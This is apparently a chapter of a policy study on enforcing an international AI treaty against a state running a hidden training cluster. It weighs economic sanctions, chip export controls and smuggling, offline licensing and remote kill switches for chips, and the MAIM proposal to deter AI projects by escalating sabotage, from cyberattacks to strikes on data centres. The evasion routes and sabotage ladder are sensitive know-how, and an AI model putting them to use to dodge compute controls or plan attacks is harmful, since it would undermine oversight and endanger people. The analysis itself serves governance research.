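The problem is acute for an AI agreement. If the treaty warned of sanctions and B cheated anyway, B either thought it could bear them or expected to escape detection. If B thought it could bear them, A would have to threaten something worse than B had planned for. If B expected to escape detection, a private threat of sanctions as soon as A finds the site might still work, because B now knows it has been caught.

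### North Korea

North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons. The Security Council imposed no sanctions in response. China, North Korea's main supplier of food and fuel, opposed them.

In September 2005 the US Treasury accused Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, of laundering money for North Korea. Depositors rushed to withdraw their savings, the Macau authorities froze about $25 million of North Korean money, and banks elsewhere began to refuse North Korean business. North Korea boycotted nuclear talks for the next year and tested its first bomb on 9 October 2006.

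Five days later the Security Council banned sales of heavy weapons and luxury goods to North Korea and ordered states to freeze assets linked to its weapons programmes. In 2007, after the United States agreed to release the $25 million, North Korea shut down its reactor at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil. The deal broke down over verification, and North Korea tested another bomb in 2009.

The UN Security Council did not impose severe sanctions on North Korea until 2016 and 2017, when it banned coal and most other exports and limited oil supplies. North Korea's recorded exports fell from about $2.8 billion in 2016 to about $240 million in 2018. In February 2019 Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle the Yongbyon nuclear complex if the UN lifted the main sanctions of those two years. President Trump wanted North Korea to give up more, and the talks collapsed.

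Since then the pressure has weakened. In March 2024 Russia, which has bought North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored the UN sanctions. The FBI blames North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, six times the country's recorded exports in 2018.

Sanctions probably helped bring Kim to the talks, but they came after North Korea had tested several bombs. The United States could add little by itself because its embargo had already ended almost all trade between the two countries, as Hufbauer and colleagues pointed out in 2007.

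### Iran

An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. The International Atomic Energy Agency found that Iran had violated its obligations and reported it to the Security Council, as Wasil and colleagues recount, and UN sanctions began in December 2006. For years they did not stop the programme, which grew from a test line of 164 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in 2006 to about 19,000 in 2013.

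From 2012 the United States and the European Union targeted Iran's oil income. The American measures blocked payments to Iran's central bank instead of stopping tankers, so even countries that wanted the oil had trouble paying for it. Iacoviello (2025), in *International Economic Sanctions*, credits this with closing off many of Iran's alternatives. The EU also stopped buying the oil, and SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks, cut off many Iranian banks. Iran's oil exports roughly halved, and its currency lost more than half its value. In June 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani president after he promised to seek relief from sanctions.

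Under the July 2015 deal, Iran gave up about 98% of its enriched uranium and removed two-thirds of its centrifuges. Its *breakout time*, the time it would need to produce enough material for one bomb, rose from two or three months to about a year. The United States also conceded that Iran could keep enriching some uranium.

In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the deal and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying. His government demanded that Iran end all enrichment and stop supporting armed groups across the Middle East. Iran's oil exports fell further than they had in 2012, but Iran did not accept the demands. It kept to the deal's limits for about a year and then began to exceed them. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade and well above the deal's limit of 3.67%.

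The UN sanctions returned in September 2025 through the 2015 nuclear deal's snapback clause, after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. According to The American Conservative, Iran's Supreme National Security Council still wanted an end to sanctions and the release of frozen assets before it would reopen the Strait of Hormuz during the 2026 war. Iran wanted relief throughout, but pressure alone did not make it accept the American terms.

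The sanctions on Iran before 2015 had a narrower aim and wider international support than those after 2018. At that time, Iran could also expect the other side to lift them if it complied. Iacoviello calls the difficulty of making such a promise believable the commitment problem. It got worse after 2018, because Iran had complied once and still lost the sanctions relief. The two periods differ in too many ways to show which of these conditions mattered most.

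### Sanctions against a large economy

In Hufbauer's data, the median sanctioning country or coalition had an economy 105 times the size of its target's, whereas the American economy is only about one and a half times the size of China's. The data therefore include few cases comparable to a dispute between the United States and China over a secret training run.

In April 2025 the United States raised its tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145%. China raised its own to 125% and began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Rare earths are metals used in electric motors, disk drives and missiles, and China refines about 90% of the world's supply. Carmakers soon ran short of magnets, and Ford stopped a factory in Chicago for a week. In May the United States cut its new tariffs to 30% and China cut its to 10%. In July the US government said it would again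 let Nvidia sell China the H20, a chip it had blocked in April, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked this to the agreement on rare earths.

The same thing happened again that autumn. In September the United States extended its restrictions on listed companies to subsidiaries they owned at least half of. On 9 October China announced much broader rare-earth controls, which would have covered some products made abroad with Chinese material. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. On 30 October he and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, and the two sides suspended these measures for a year. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20.

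China got results by withholding a cheap material that American factories could not quickly replace. If the United States imposed sanctions over a breach of an AI agreement, China could do so again, and American carmakers and weapons manufacturers would ask their government to settle. The United States also has leverage over China, which still sells it a great deal.

Smaller states are more exposed to retaliation. When the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned chip company Nexperia in late September 2025, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory within days. European and Japanese carmakers began to run out of parts, and the Dutch government suspended its takeover order in November.

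Sanctions are also slow compared with a training run. B's 10,000 chips would pass 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, in 2.3 days. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals that would start regulating training at thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, and B's site could reach the highest in 23 days. In 4.4 years, the average length of a successful case in Hufbauer's data, the site could do almost 700 times as much training as the MIRI limit allows.

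North Korea and Iran accepted heavy economic losses for weapons that would mainly protect their governments from attack. B's leaders may accept larger losses if they expect superintelligence to give them lasting military dominance. Sanctions are therefore more useful against a state that cheats for ordinary commercial gain, or for getting a site inspected after the first run has finished.

### Companies, suppliers, investors and researchers

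Sanctions on a company can work much faster than sanctions on a country. ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, had sold goods illegally to Iran and North Korea and then broken its settlement with the US government. In April 2018 the United States barred American firms from supplying it. ZTE stopped its main operations within a month, and in June it agreed to pay $1 billion and replace its board.

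But ZTE depended on American parts. The Chinese AI developer Zhipu kept releasing models after the Commerce Department listed it in January 2025, and it went public in Hong Kong a year later. A government can also direct money to a company it wants to protect. Iacoviello describes a study which found that the 2014 American sanctions on Russian companies left less credit for firms the United States had not listed, and that those firms shrank more than the listed ones. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, puts the success rate of most targeted sanctions at only about 20%.

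A should therefore respond to a secret AI project by looking for people and companies with something to lose outside B. The project itself may have nothing to lose there, but it may need cooling equipment, transformers and network switches from firms that also sell to A and its allies. Those firms might refuse an order if they knew that supplying a hidden cluster would put them on a sanctions list. An investment fund with offices in several countries might refuse to finance the building for the same reason. Such measures work best before the site is complete, because B needs few outside suppliers once the chips are running.

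Researchers may want to travel, keep savings abroad or take a foreign job later, so A could refuse visas to those who knowingly work on a forbidden run and offer residence to any who leave it. But A should not treat every engineer from B as a suspect. In 1950 the United States accused Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, of communist sympathies. It restricted his movements for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the missile programme.

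### The first week of sanctions

In the invented case, A suspects B's site on Monday and receives B's unconvincing photographs on Saturday. Suppose that each year B's economy produces $4 trillion and B sells A $100 billion of goods. B also refines most of the world's supply of a metal that A's industry needs. A buys only $200 million of the metal a year, but factories that make $150 billion of goods a year cannot run without it. The factories have enough of the metal in stock for six weeks.

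While A puts the chance of a breach at only 30%, it should prepare its list and warn B privately. By Sunday it could go further.

| A's measure | When B would feel it | What B could do in return |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the site owner's accounts in A | Hours | Freeze the accounts of a company from A |
| Bar A's companies from dealing with the owner and its suppliers | Weeks, as spare parts and software support run out | List one of A's chip companies, or open an investigation into it |
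| Refuse visas to the project's managers and engineers | At once | Refuse visas to A's business travellers |
| Put a 25% tariff on all goods from B | Months | Stop exporting the metal |

A should freeze the account without warning, because the owner could otherwise move the money in an afternoon. Before doing so, A must check that no investment treaty protects the account. A can threaten the other measures before imposing them, because a threat does A no harm if B gives way.

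The tariff would be a mistake. If it cut B's sales to A by 30%, B would lose $30 billion a year in sales, about 0.75% of its economy. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions seeking a major policy change cost the target an average of 0.7% of national income when they failed and 5.5% when they succeeded. To reach 5.5%, sanctions would have to cost B $220 billion a year, which is more than twice its sales to A, so only a coalition could impose them.

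B's reply would cost A nothing for six weeks and then up to $2.9 billion a week. A's total losses would overtake B's during the eighth week, and by then the site could have done 24 times the forbidden amount of training. If the tariff broke a trade treaty, A would also struggle to defend it as a countermeasure, because B's yearly loss would be almost 100 times the price of the hidden chips.

Hufbauer and colleagues advise governments to impose sanctions hard and early, because slow escalation gives the target time to adapt. Iacoviello criticizes the sanctions on Russia between 2014 and 2022 on the same grounds. A cannot fully follow this advice while it is unsure whether B breached the agreement, but it can apply the narrow measures all at once. It should ask for something B can do within days, such as admitting inspectors, and promise in writing to lift every measure as soon as B does it.

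A should also buy more of the metal before threatening anyone. At the current price, another six months' supply would cost about $100 million. With the six weeks' stock A already holds, that would keep its factories running for 32 weeks after B stopped its exports.

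## Cutting off computing power

*Compute denial* means withholding or disabling the chips, chipmaking machines or cloud services that a state needs for AI development. Tariffs and frozen accounts put pressure on State B's economy, but its training run can continue as long as it has electricity, engineers and chips. Of these, chips are the hardest to replace.

### A few companies make the chips

An AI chip has a logic die, which does the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory beside the die that feed it data. Making the best logic dies requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print very fine patterns on silicon. Koopmanschap and Barten list the few companies that can do each step. They conclude that if tracking new AI chips failed, governments could halt production instead. The last column of the table draws on Epoch AI.

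| What a chip needs | Who makes it | China's position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML, in the Netherlands, alone | Cannot buy them, and probably won't make its own until after 2030 |
| Advanced logic dies | TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all | SMIC's best process fits half as many transistors into the same area as the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's latest chips |
| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) and Micron (United States) | CXMT and XMC are starting production |

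HBM is the most evenly divided of these markets, yet SK Hynix still shipped about 62% of it in mid-2025, compared with 21% for Micron and 17% for Samsung. The United States makes few of these products itself, but its export law also covers foreign products made with American technology, so it can restrict what TSMC sells.

### What China can make for itself

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's are far more powerful. In H100-equivalents, the totals are 880,000 and 23 million, so Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power. Memory is the main constraint:

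| Huawei chips made in 2026 | Memory they use |
|---|---|
| 750,000 | Slower memory that isn't HBM, probably Chinese |
| 430,000 | Samsung HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled |
| 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 80,000 | Other smuggled HBM |

About a third of these chips therefore depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Epoch AI assumes the stockpile will run out this year. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even 240,000 may be too high, because *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

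Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its electrical power from the cooling equipment in satellite pictures, then worked out which Huawei chips would fill it. Their estimate was 81,000 H100-equivalents (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000). SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

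China is therefore far behind in a race to train the largest models, but it has more than enough chips to break an agreement with a low compute ceiling. If Horinger's chips reached half their top speed, the site could perform 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. Huawei makes chips equivalent to State B's 10,000 hidden H100s every four days.

### Six ways to deny compute

| Measure | Who controls it | How soon it stops a run | Can A undo it? | Legal ground |
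|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse new chips | Governments of the countries that design or make them | It doesn't, if B already has the chips | Yes | Retorsion, or a countermeasure if A promised the chips |
| Refuse chip-making machines, parts and repairs | Mainly the United States, the Netherlands and Japan | It doesn't; B's chip output falls over months or years | Yes | The same |
| Close cloud accounts | The cloud company and its government | Minutes to days | Yes, if the company keeps the customer's data | Retorsion unless a treaty promised access |
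| Require B to surrender hardware | B, unless inspectors already hold the chips | Weeks | Yes, if someone stores the chips safely | A treaty term, or B's consent |
| Let the chips' operating licences lapse | Whoever issues the licences | When the current licence runs out | Yes, within minutes | None needed if the treaty allows it; a countermeasure if A promised renewal |
| Disable chips remotely | Whoever holds the codes | Seconds, if the chips are connected | Yes for a lock, no for damage | Usually a countermeasure, unless B agreed to it |

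Refusing to supply or repair chipmaking machines affects chip factories rather than data centres. The machines need spare parts, software and visits from engineers. In October 2022 the United States barred its citizens and residents from supporting advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence, and within days American equipment makers withdrew staff from the Chinese memory maker YMTC. The damage did not last, and Downing describes YMTC's business as booming four years later.

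Cloud access is the quickest source of computing power to cut off. In July 2025 Microsoft blocked the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy's access to its email after the European Union imposed sanctions on the company. Microsoft restored the service about a week later, after Nayara sued. Cloud access matters a great deal to China. It will rent about 1 million H100-equivalents of foreign computing power in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews (2026), citing the South China Morning Post. The 2026 amount is more than Huawei will make this year. But a state hiding a forbidden training run has good reason not to rent the chips from its rival.

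Surrender usually requires the offender's cooperation. Libya, which wanted to end its isolation, gave up its nuclear weapons programme in December 2003, and the following month an American aircraft flew about 25 tonnes of its equipment to Tennessee. B's 10,000 chips, in their servers, would weigh about 160 tonnes, which a few lorries could carry if B cooperated. Unless the treaty lets its council order a surrender, as the MIRI draft does, A can demand only that B bring the chips under monitoring. Sending troops to collect them would be a use of force.

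### The American controls since 2022

The longest test of compute denial is the American effort to limit China's AI chips. It began on 7 October 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended it a year later. The bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports. Its rules have changed often, and sellers have adapted to them:

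| Date | American rule | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Sellers need a licence to send China the best AI chips and chip-making machines | Nvidia sold China the H800, an H100 with slower links between chips |
| October 2023 | The controls cover the H800 too | Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20 |
| December 2024 | The controls cover HBM | Huawei used its stockpile |
| January 2025 | The "Diffusion Rule" would set up licensing worldwide | The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule |
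| April to July 2025 | The government blocks the H20, then allows it again | Beijing discouraged companies from buying it |
| January 2026 | Officials consider licences for chips such as the H200 case by case | Chinese buyers ordered few |
| November 2026 | The controls cover chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | Suppliers halted shipments to Southeast Asia |

Before January 2026, US officials refused by default to license exports of chips like the H200 to China, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) explains. Under the new policy, published in the Federal Register, a seller could ship China no more than half as many of a given chip as it shipped to US customers, and the buyer had to screen remote users.

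The current rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) summarises its main parts. A seller needs a licence to send AI chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Linked data centres count as a single centre. Sellers also need a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule.

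The stated aim of the new restrictions is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The restrictions would not enforce a ceiling as low as the MIRI draft's 10^24 FLOP. They define "significant" as more than 12 million units of processing power, or about 760 H100s, and a customer who rented just under that amount could reach the draft's ceiling in a month. A customer already renting 10,000 H100s could do 39 times that much training during the 90 days. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that a Chinese company can also legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from China.

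### Smuggled chips

Smugglers have supplied China with chips throughout. In December 2025 US prosecutors announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. At $31,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, half the number at B's site. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over $390 million of servers that officials suspected contained Nvidia chips. CyberScoop reports that Megaspeed, a company under scrutiny in Washington, made deals with Nvidia for $12 billion of chips, some of which may have gone to China.

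Estimates of the total are much larger. Researchers at CNAS estimate that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Nanos and colleagues think that restricted Nvidia chips together drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At about a kilowatt per H100, that would be about 1.5 million H100s.

Part of Nanos and colleagues' evidence for smuggling is a gap in the trade figures. China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China, because China counts servers by where they were made and Taiwan by where it sent them. The gap includes legal trade in ordinary servers. But the servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia in 2026 cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, which is the price of AI servers. Nanos and colleagues value this trade at about $11 billion or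 more in 2026. The estimate is uncertain, but the prices are hard to explain without large-scale smuggling.

Supply can stop quickly when companies fear punishment, as the reaction to the November rule shows. By 4 December, Nvidia had reportedly told its manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and Dell and Super Micro had told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Banks had paused loans for related projects.

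### What the controls did to Chinese models

The controls did not keep Chinese developers below the MIRI ceiling. In January 2025, 27 months after the first rules, DeepSeek released R1, which took about four times as much training compute as the ceiling allows. R1 was built from V3, which DeepSeek had trained on 2,048 H800s, the chip Nvidia designed to comply with those rules.

Export controls on chips probably did hold Chinese developers back. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and badly documented, and expects developers to prefer Western chips for training for years. They can use Chinese chips at extra cost when they have to. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*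 examines. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, estimates that before November the American lead was three to six months, and expects it to grow to nine because the United States and its AI companies acted that month against smuggled chips, rented chips and the copying of American models' outputs.

Nobody knows how far ahead China would be without the controls. A delay of a few months is useful in a race, but it is a weak response to a breach because B's run takes days.

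### Why stopping supply leaves the present run alone

Suppose A and all its allies stop selling chips to B, smuggling ends, B makes no chips of its own, and 10% of B's chips fail each year. After three years, B still has about 73% of its stock (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

| Years after the cut-off | Chips still working | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 2.3 days |
| 1 | 9,000 | 2.6 days |
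| 2 | 8,100 | 2.9 days |
| 3 | 7,290 | 3.2 days |

A's action doesn't affect the training run already under way. Over the three years, the site could do about 400 times the forbidden amount of training, 14% less than if no chip had failed. Half the chips would still work after six and a half years. The 10% annual failure rate is an assumption, but even at 20%, 51% of B's chips would still work after three years, and B could use them to pass the ceiling in four and a half days.

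Whether a cut-off hampers B's future runs depends on what other developers do. If their largest runs kept growing fourfold a year, they would be 64 times bigger after three years while B's stock had shrunk to 73%, so B would fall behind by a factor of almost 90. Under an agreement that holds everyone below a fixed ceiling, nobody else's runs grow and B's old chips stay as dangerous as they were. They could become more dangerous if the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, because B's remaining 7,290 chips would then do as much after three years as about 200,000 chips can today.

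Refusing chips therefore works best early. If inspectors or intelligence agencies notice B's buyers collecting chips for an unexplained site, stopping the last 8,000 deliveries prevents most of the cluster from being built.

### Chips that need permission to run

To stop a run in progress, A needs some control over chips that B already holds. *Offline licensing* would provide it as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds into each chip an identity number and a way to check the licensing body's digital signature.
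2. The licensing body issues a signed file that lets that chip do a set amount of work.
3. The chip checks the signature, counts its work and stops when it has used up the allowance.
4. The owner loads a new file, which it can carry in on a memory stick, so the chip never has to connect to a network.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that includes offline licensing, training limits built into the hardware, and automatic shutdown of clusters that exceed those limits. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, three include offline licensing and four include remote kill switches.

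How much computing B can still do depends on how long each licence lasts. The next table assumes that B's 10,000 chips receive new licences and start a forbidden run just before A stops renewing the licences.

| Licence lasts | Training before the chips stop | Multiple of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.43 |
| 2 days | 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.86 |
| 7 days | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 3 |
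| 30 days | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 13 |

A licence would have to last less than 2.3 days to keep this run below the ceiling, though a weekly licence would still stop a three-month run within a week. At a site the size of Horinger, the licence would have to last less than seven hours, so it makes more sense to license an amount of computation than a number of days. If a cluster's chips together held allowances for half the ceiling, the cluster would stop at that amount, whatever its size.

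With a remote switch, by contrast, the chip keeps running until it receives a command to stop. In 2022 Russian troops took about $5 million of farm machinery from a dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine, and sent some of it to Chechnya, where it wouldn't start because someone had locked it remotely. The lock worked because the machines were still connected. A hidden data centre can disconnect so that the command never reaches it. Licences are therefore the better tool against a secret project, while a remote switch may be enough for declared data centres that serve customers online.

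Neither works on chips that lack the mechanism, and today's chips lack it. Scher and Thiergart think one version, a secure processor attached to each chip, could be ready in less than two years and then added to existing chips. A tamper-proof case would destroy the chip if anyone opened it. But engineers could add the processor only to chips they can reach, so B's hidden 10,000 would go on working without licences. By the earlier calculation, 73% would still be working three years later. B's own chip industry would have no reason to make chips that A could control. Licensing would help most against smuggling, because a smuggled chip would stop when its first allowance ran out, and its new owner would have to ask for another.

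### The risks of a switch

Whoever controls the licences can shut down the hospitals, banks and companies that run on the chips, so A could threaten to do this in a trade dispute unrelated to AI safety. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoor" risks in the H20, after American legislators had proposed requiring location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors or kill switches and should never have them. Buyers have good reason to avoid chips that they suspect contain a kill switch.

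An attacker might also steal the signing key and use it to license every smuggled chip or, if the same key controlled a remote switch, to shut down a country's data centres. Several governments could each hold part of the key, so that neither a single theft nor a dispute with one government would be enough to misuse it. But any government whose part is needed could then block a renewal, and B would want a say over its own licences. Longer licences protect users better if the licensing body fails, but do less to stop a forbidden run.

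A can avoid cutting off B's civilian services if the chips can distinguish training from ordinary use, or if the hardware makes large-scale training impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how fast groups of chips exchange data with each other. For example, 128 chips could have fast links within their group but only a slow link to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions, which takes little outside traffic, but it could not train efficiently with thousands of other chips. A could apply this limit to B's declared data centres instead of switching them off. The limit might become less effective as researchers learn to train across slow connections.

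### Does denial build up a rival's industry?

A government that cannot buy chips has a strong reason to make them. Analysts expect Chinese-made AI accelerators to supply 90% of China's domestic market (Tom's Hardware, *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*). Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, links the shift to Chinese chips to Beijing's push for self-reliance and Nvidia's retreat.

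Even a large share of China's chip market can amount to a small supply. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei cannot meet its orders at home. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output in 2028 even if it smuggled ten times as much usable HBM as its whole domestic supply. The evidence so far supports the view that China will stay well behind for several years. It is harder to say how much of China's effort to make its own chips was caused by the controls, since Beijing was pursuing self-sufficiency well before 2022.

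For an AI safety agreement, the lead in chip production matters less than the number of chips outside the monitored supply chain. If 10,000 Huawei chips are enough to exceed the agreement's ceiling on computing power, Nvidia's output between now and 2028 is irrelevant. As China builds its own supply chain, inspectors who track chips from the factory will also need access to Chinese factories, which Beijing would have to grant.

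### Supply in return for compliance

Because the United States has little left to withhold from China, it would have to offer chips as a reward for compliance. It did something similar for a friendly country in July 2026, when a rule in the Federal Register (2026) gave the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies access to advanced chips without a licence, in line with a cooperation agreement on AI.

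The reward for China could be large. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s exported in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. It argues against the sale because the chips would help Chinese laboratories close the gap. Under an agreement, A also could not take the chips back.

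Renting chips to B instead of selling them would preserve A's leverage. If A sells B 1,000 chips a month for three years, B owns 18,000 of them halfway through, and by the end A has nothing left to withhold. If A rents B the use of chips in monitored data centres outside B, it can cut off access to all of them at any time. B would object that it could lose access over an unrelated quarrel or a false accusation.

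Nuclear fuel suppliers face the same objection. One answer is the reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium that the International Atomic Energy Agency has kept in Kazakhstan since 2019. A country that is keeping to its inspection agreement can buy from the reserve if its usual supply fails for reasons other than its own conduct. The parties to an AI agreement could keep a similar reserve of computing power in a neutral country, open to any member that inspectors had cleared. B would then lose its supply for breaking the agreement but not for annoying A. Unlike uranium, which keeps for decades, chips are out of date within a few years, so the members would have to keep paying to replace them.

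## Sabotage and the use of force

Refusing to sell State B more chips does not affect the 10,000 it already has, and State A cannot switch those off remotely. If B also ignores sanctions and keeps inspectors out, A can stop the project only by damaging it. Methods range from corrupting a training run unnoticed to bombing the data centre. Some researchers think the threat of sabotage could keep states from building superintelligence even without a treaty, and the MIRI draft would include that threat in a treaty.

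### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known version of the idea is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Eric Schmidt was chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They called their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without suffering a devastating reply.

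The argument for deterrence by sabotage starts from what rivals would fear. A state that alone possessed superintelligence might quickly invent weapons that defeated other countries' nuclear forces, and nobody could trust it to hold back. If it lost control of the system, even its allies would be in danger. Rivals therefore have a strong motive to sabotage such a project before it succeeds. They also have the means, because advanced AI depends on huge data centres, chips from a few factories and laboratories with weak security. If every government expects sabotage, none should gain by seeking dominance.

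A government would escalate in steps, beginning with espionage and moving on to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest steps gives the rival a chance to stop and shows whether those steps are enough. Hendrycks and colleagues also advise states to tell each other what the steps are, build data centres far from cities, and use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections.

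Under mutual assured destruction, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) they threaten to act first. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They want MAIM to hold for some years, until governments can move to a verifiable arrangement.

### Knowing when to act

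A threat deters only if the other side knows what would trigger it. Hendrycks and Khoja's main trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AI systems design the next generation of AI without human researchers. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that AI takes over research gradually, so there may be no clear moment at which a state crosses the line. A rival that waits for full automation also leaves itself very little time to act. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrast this gradual change with a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable.

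Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections superintelligence arrives months or years after a recursion, and that deterrence has never needed an exact red line. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack without defining "devastating", and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Governments could clarify a vague line by talking, or by carrying out minor sabotage as a warning.

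If vague American threats protect the power grid from Chinese hackers, they should also protect American data centres from Chinese sabotage, and China's half of the mutual threat would then be weak.

An agreement with numerical limits would answer most of this objection. MIRI itself recommends earlier triggers that outsiders can observe, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. B's cluster is 625 times the permitted size, so A can tell that it breaks the rule without judging how capable B's models are.

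State A would still have to find the cluster before sabotaging it. Jason Ross Arnold warns in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published in AI Frontiers, that a government with poor information could miss a breakthrough or sabotage a harmless project. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this but say that any race to superintelligence carries the same danger, with or without their proposal. That is fair, but a government that has publicly promised to sabotage certain projects will be under more pressure to act on a doubtful report.

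MIRI also argues that using threats to obtain inspections is circular. A state cannot credibly threaten to punish violations it cannot detect, but it wants inspections because it cannot detect them. It could instead threaten something else that the other state values, but this would be closer to blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that a state will reveal its intentions if it refuses inspections and fortifies its data centres. But it might only be protecting itself against the sabotage that its rivals have announced.

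### Hidden sites and short delays

Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state could move its AI work underground, split it across several sites or rebuild after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the leading projects need data centres too large and too hot to bury easily, and that a company that stopped to build defences would fall behind.

Their answer fits the largest projects, which run on hundreds of thousands of chips. It is much less convincing for a site like B's, which draws 10 megawatts and is already about as small as satellites have reliably found. A low ceiling on training therefore gives A grounds to act earlier, but against a smaller site that is harder to find.

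MAIM also requires laboratory security to fall within a narrow range. Barnett and Scher note that laboratories must be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing their models but open enough for rival governments to watch and disrupt them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that once a project can resist covert sabotage and cyberattacks, its rivals can threaten it only with missiles, which makes the standoff dangerously unstable.

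Even successful sabotage may achieve little. Developers save copies of a model throughout its training, so after an attack they can return to the last good copy. An attack that destroys hardware through its software is unlikely to reach every chip before someone turns off the power. In the crisis simulations that MIRI describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, but this only slowed the projects and never stopped them.

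How long a delay lasts depends on whether the victim can replace what it lost. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips normally triples each year and an attack destroys part of it. The table shows how long the country would take to return to its pre-attack stock.

| Share of chips destroyed | New deliveries continue | Deliveries fall by half | Deliveries fall by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 months | 8 months | 20 months |
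| 90% | 7 months | 11 months | 25 months |
| All | 8 months | 12 months | 26 months |

Cutting off the supply of new chips matters more than destroying the last few existing ones. Sabotage is therefore more useful under an agreement that already tracks chips from the factory, because a violator would struggle to replace its losses, and is a poor method in an open race, where factories are still delivering. The table also leaves out improvements in algorithms, which no attack on hardware can undo.

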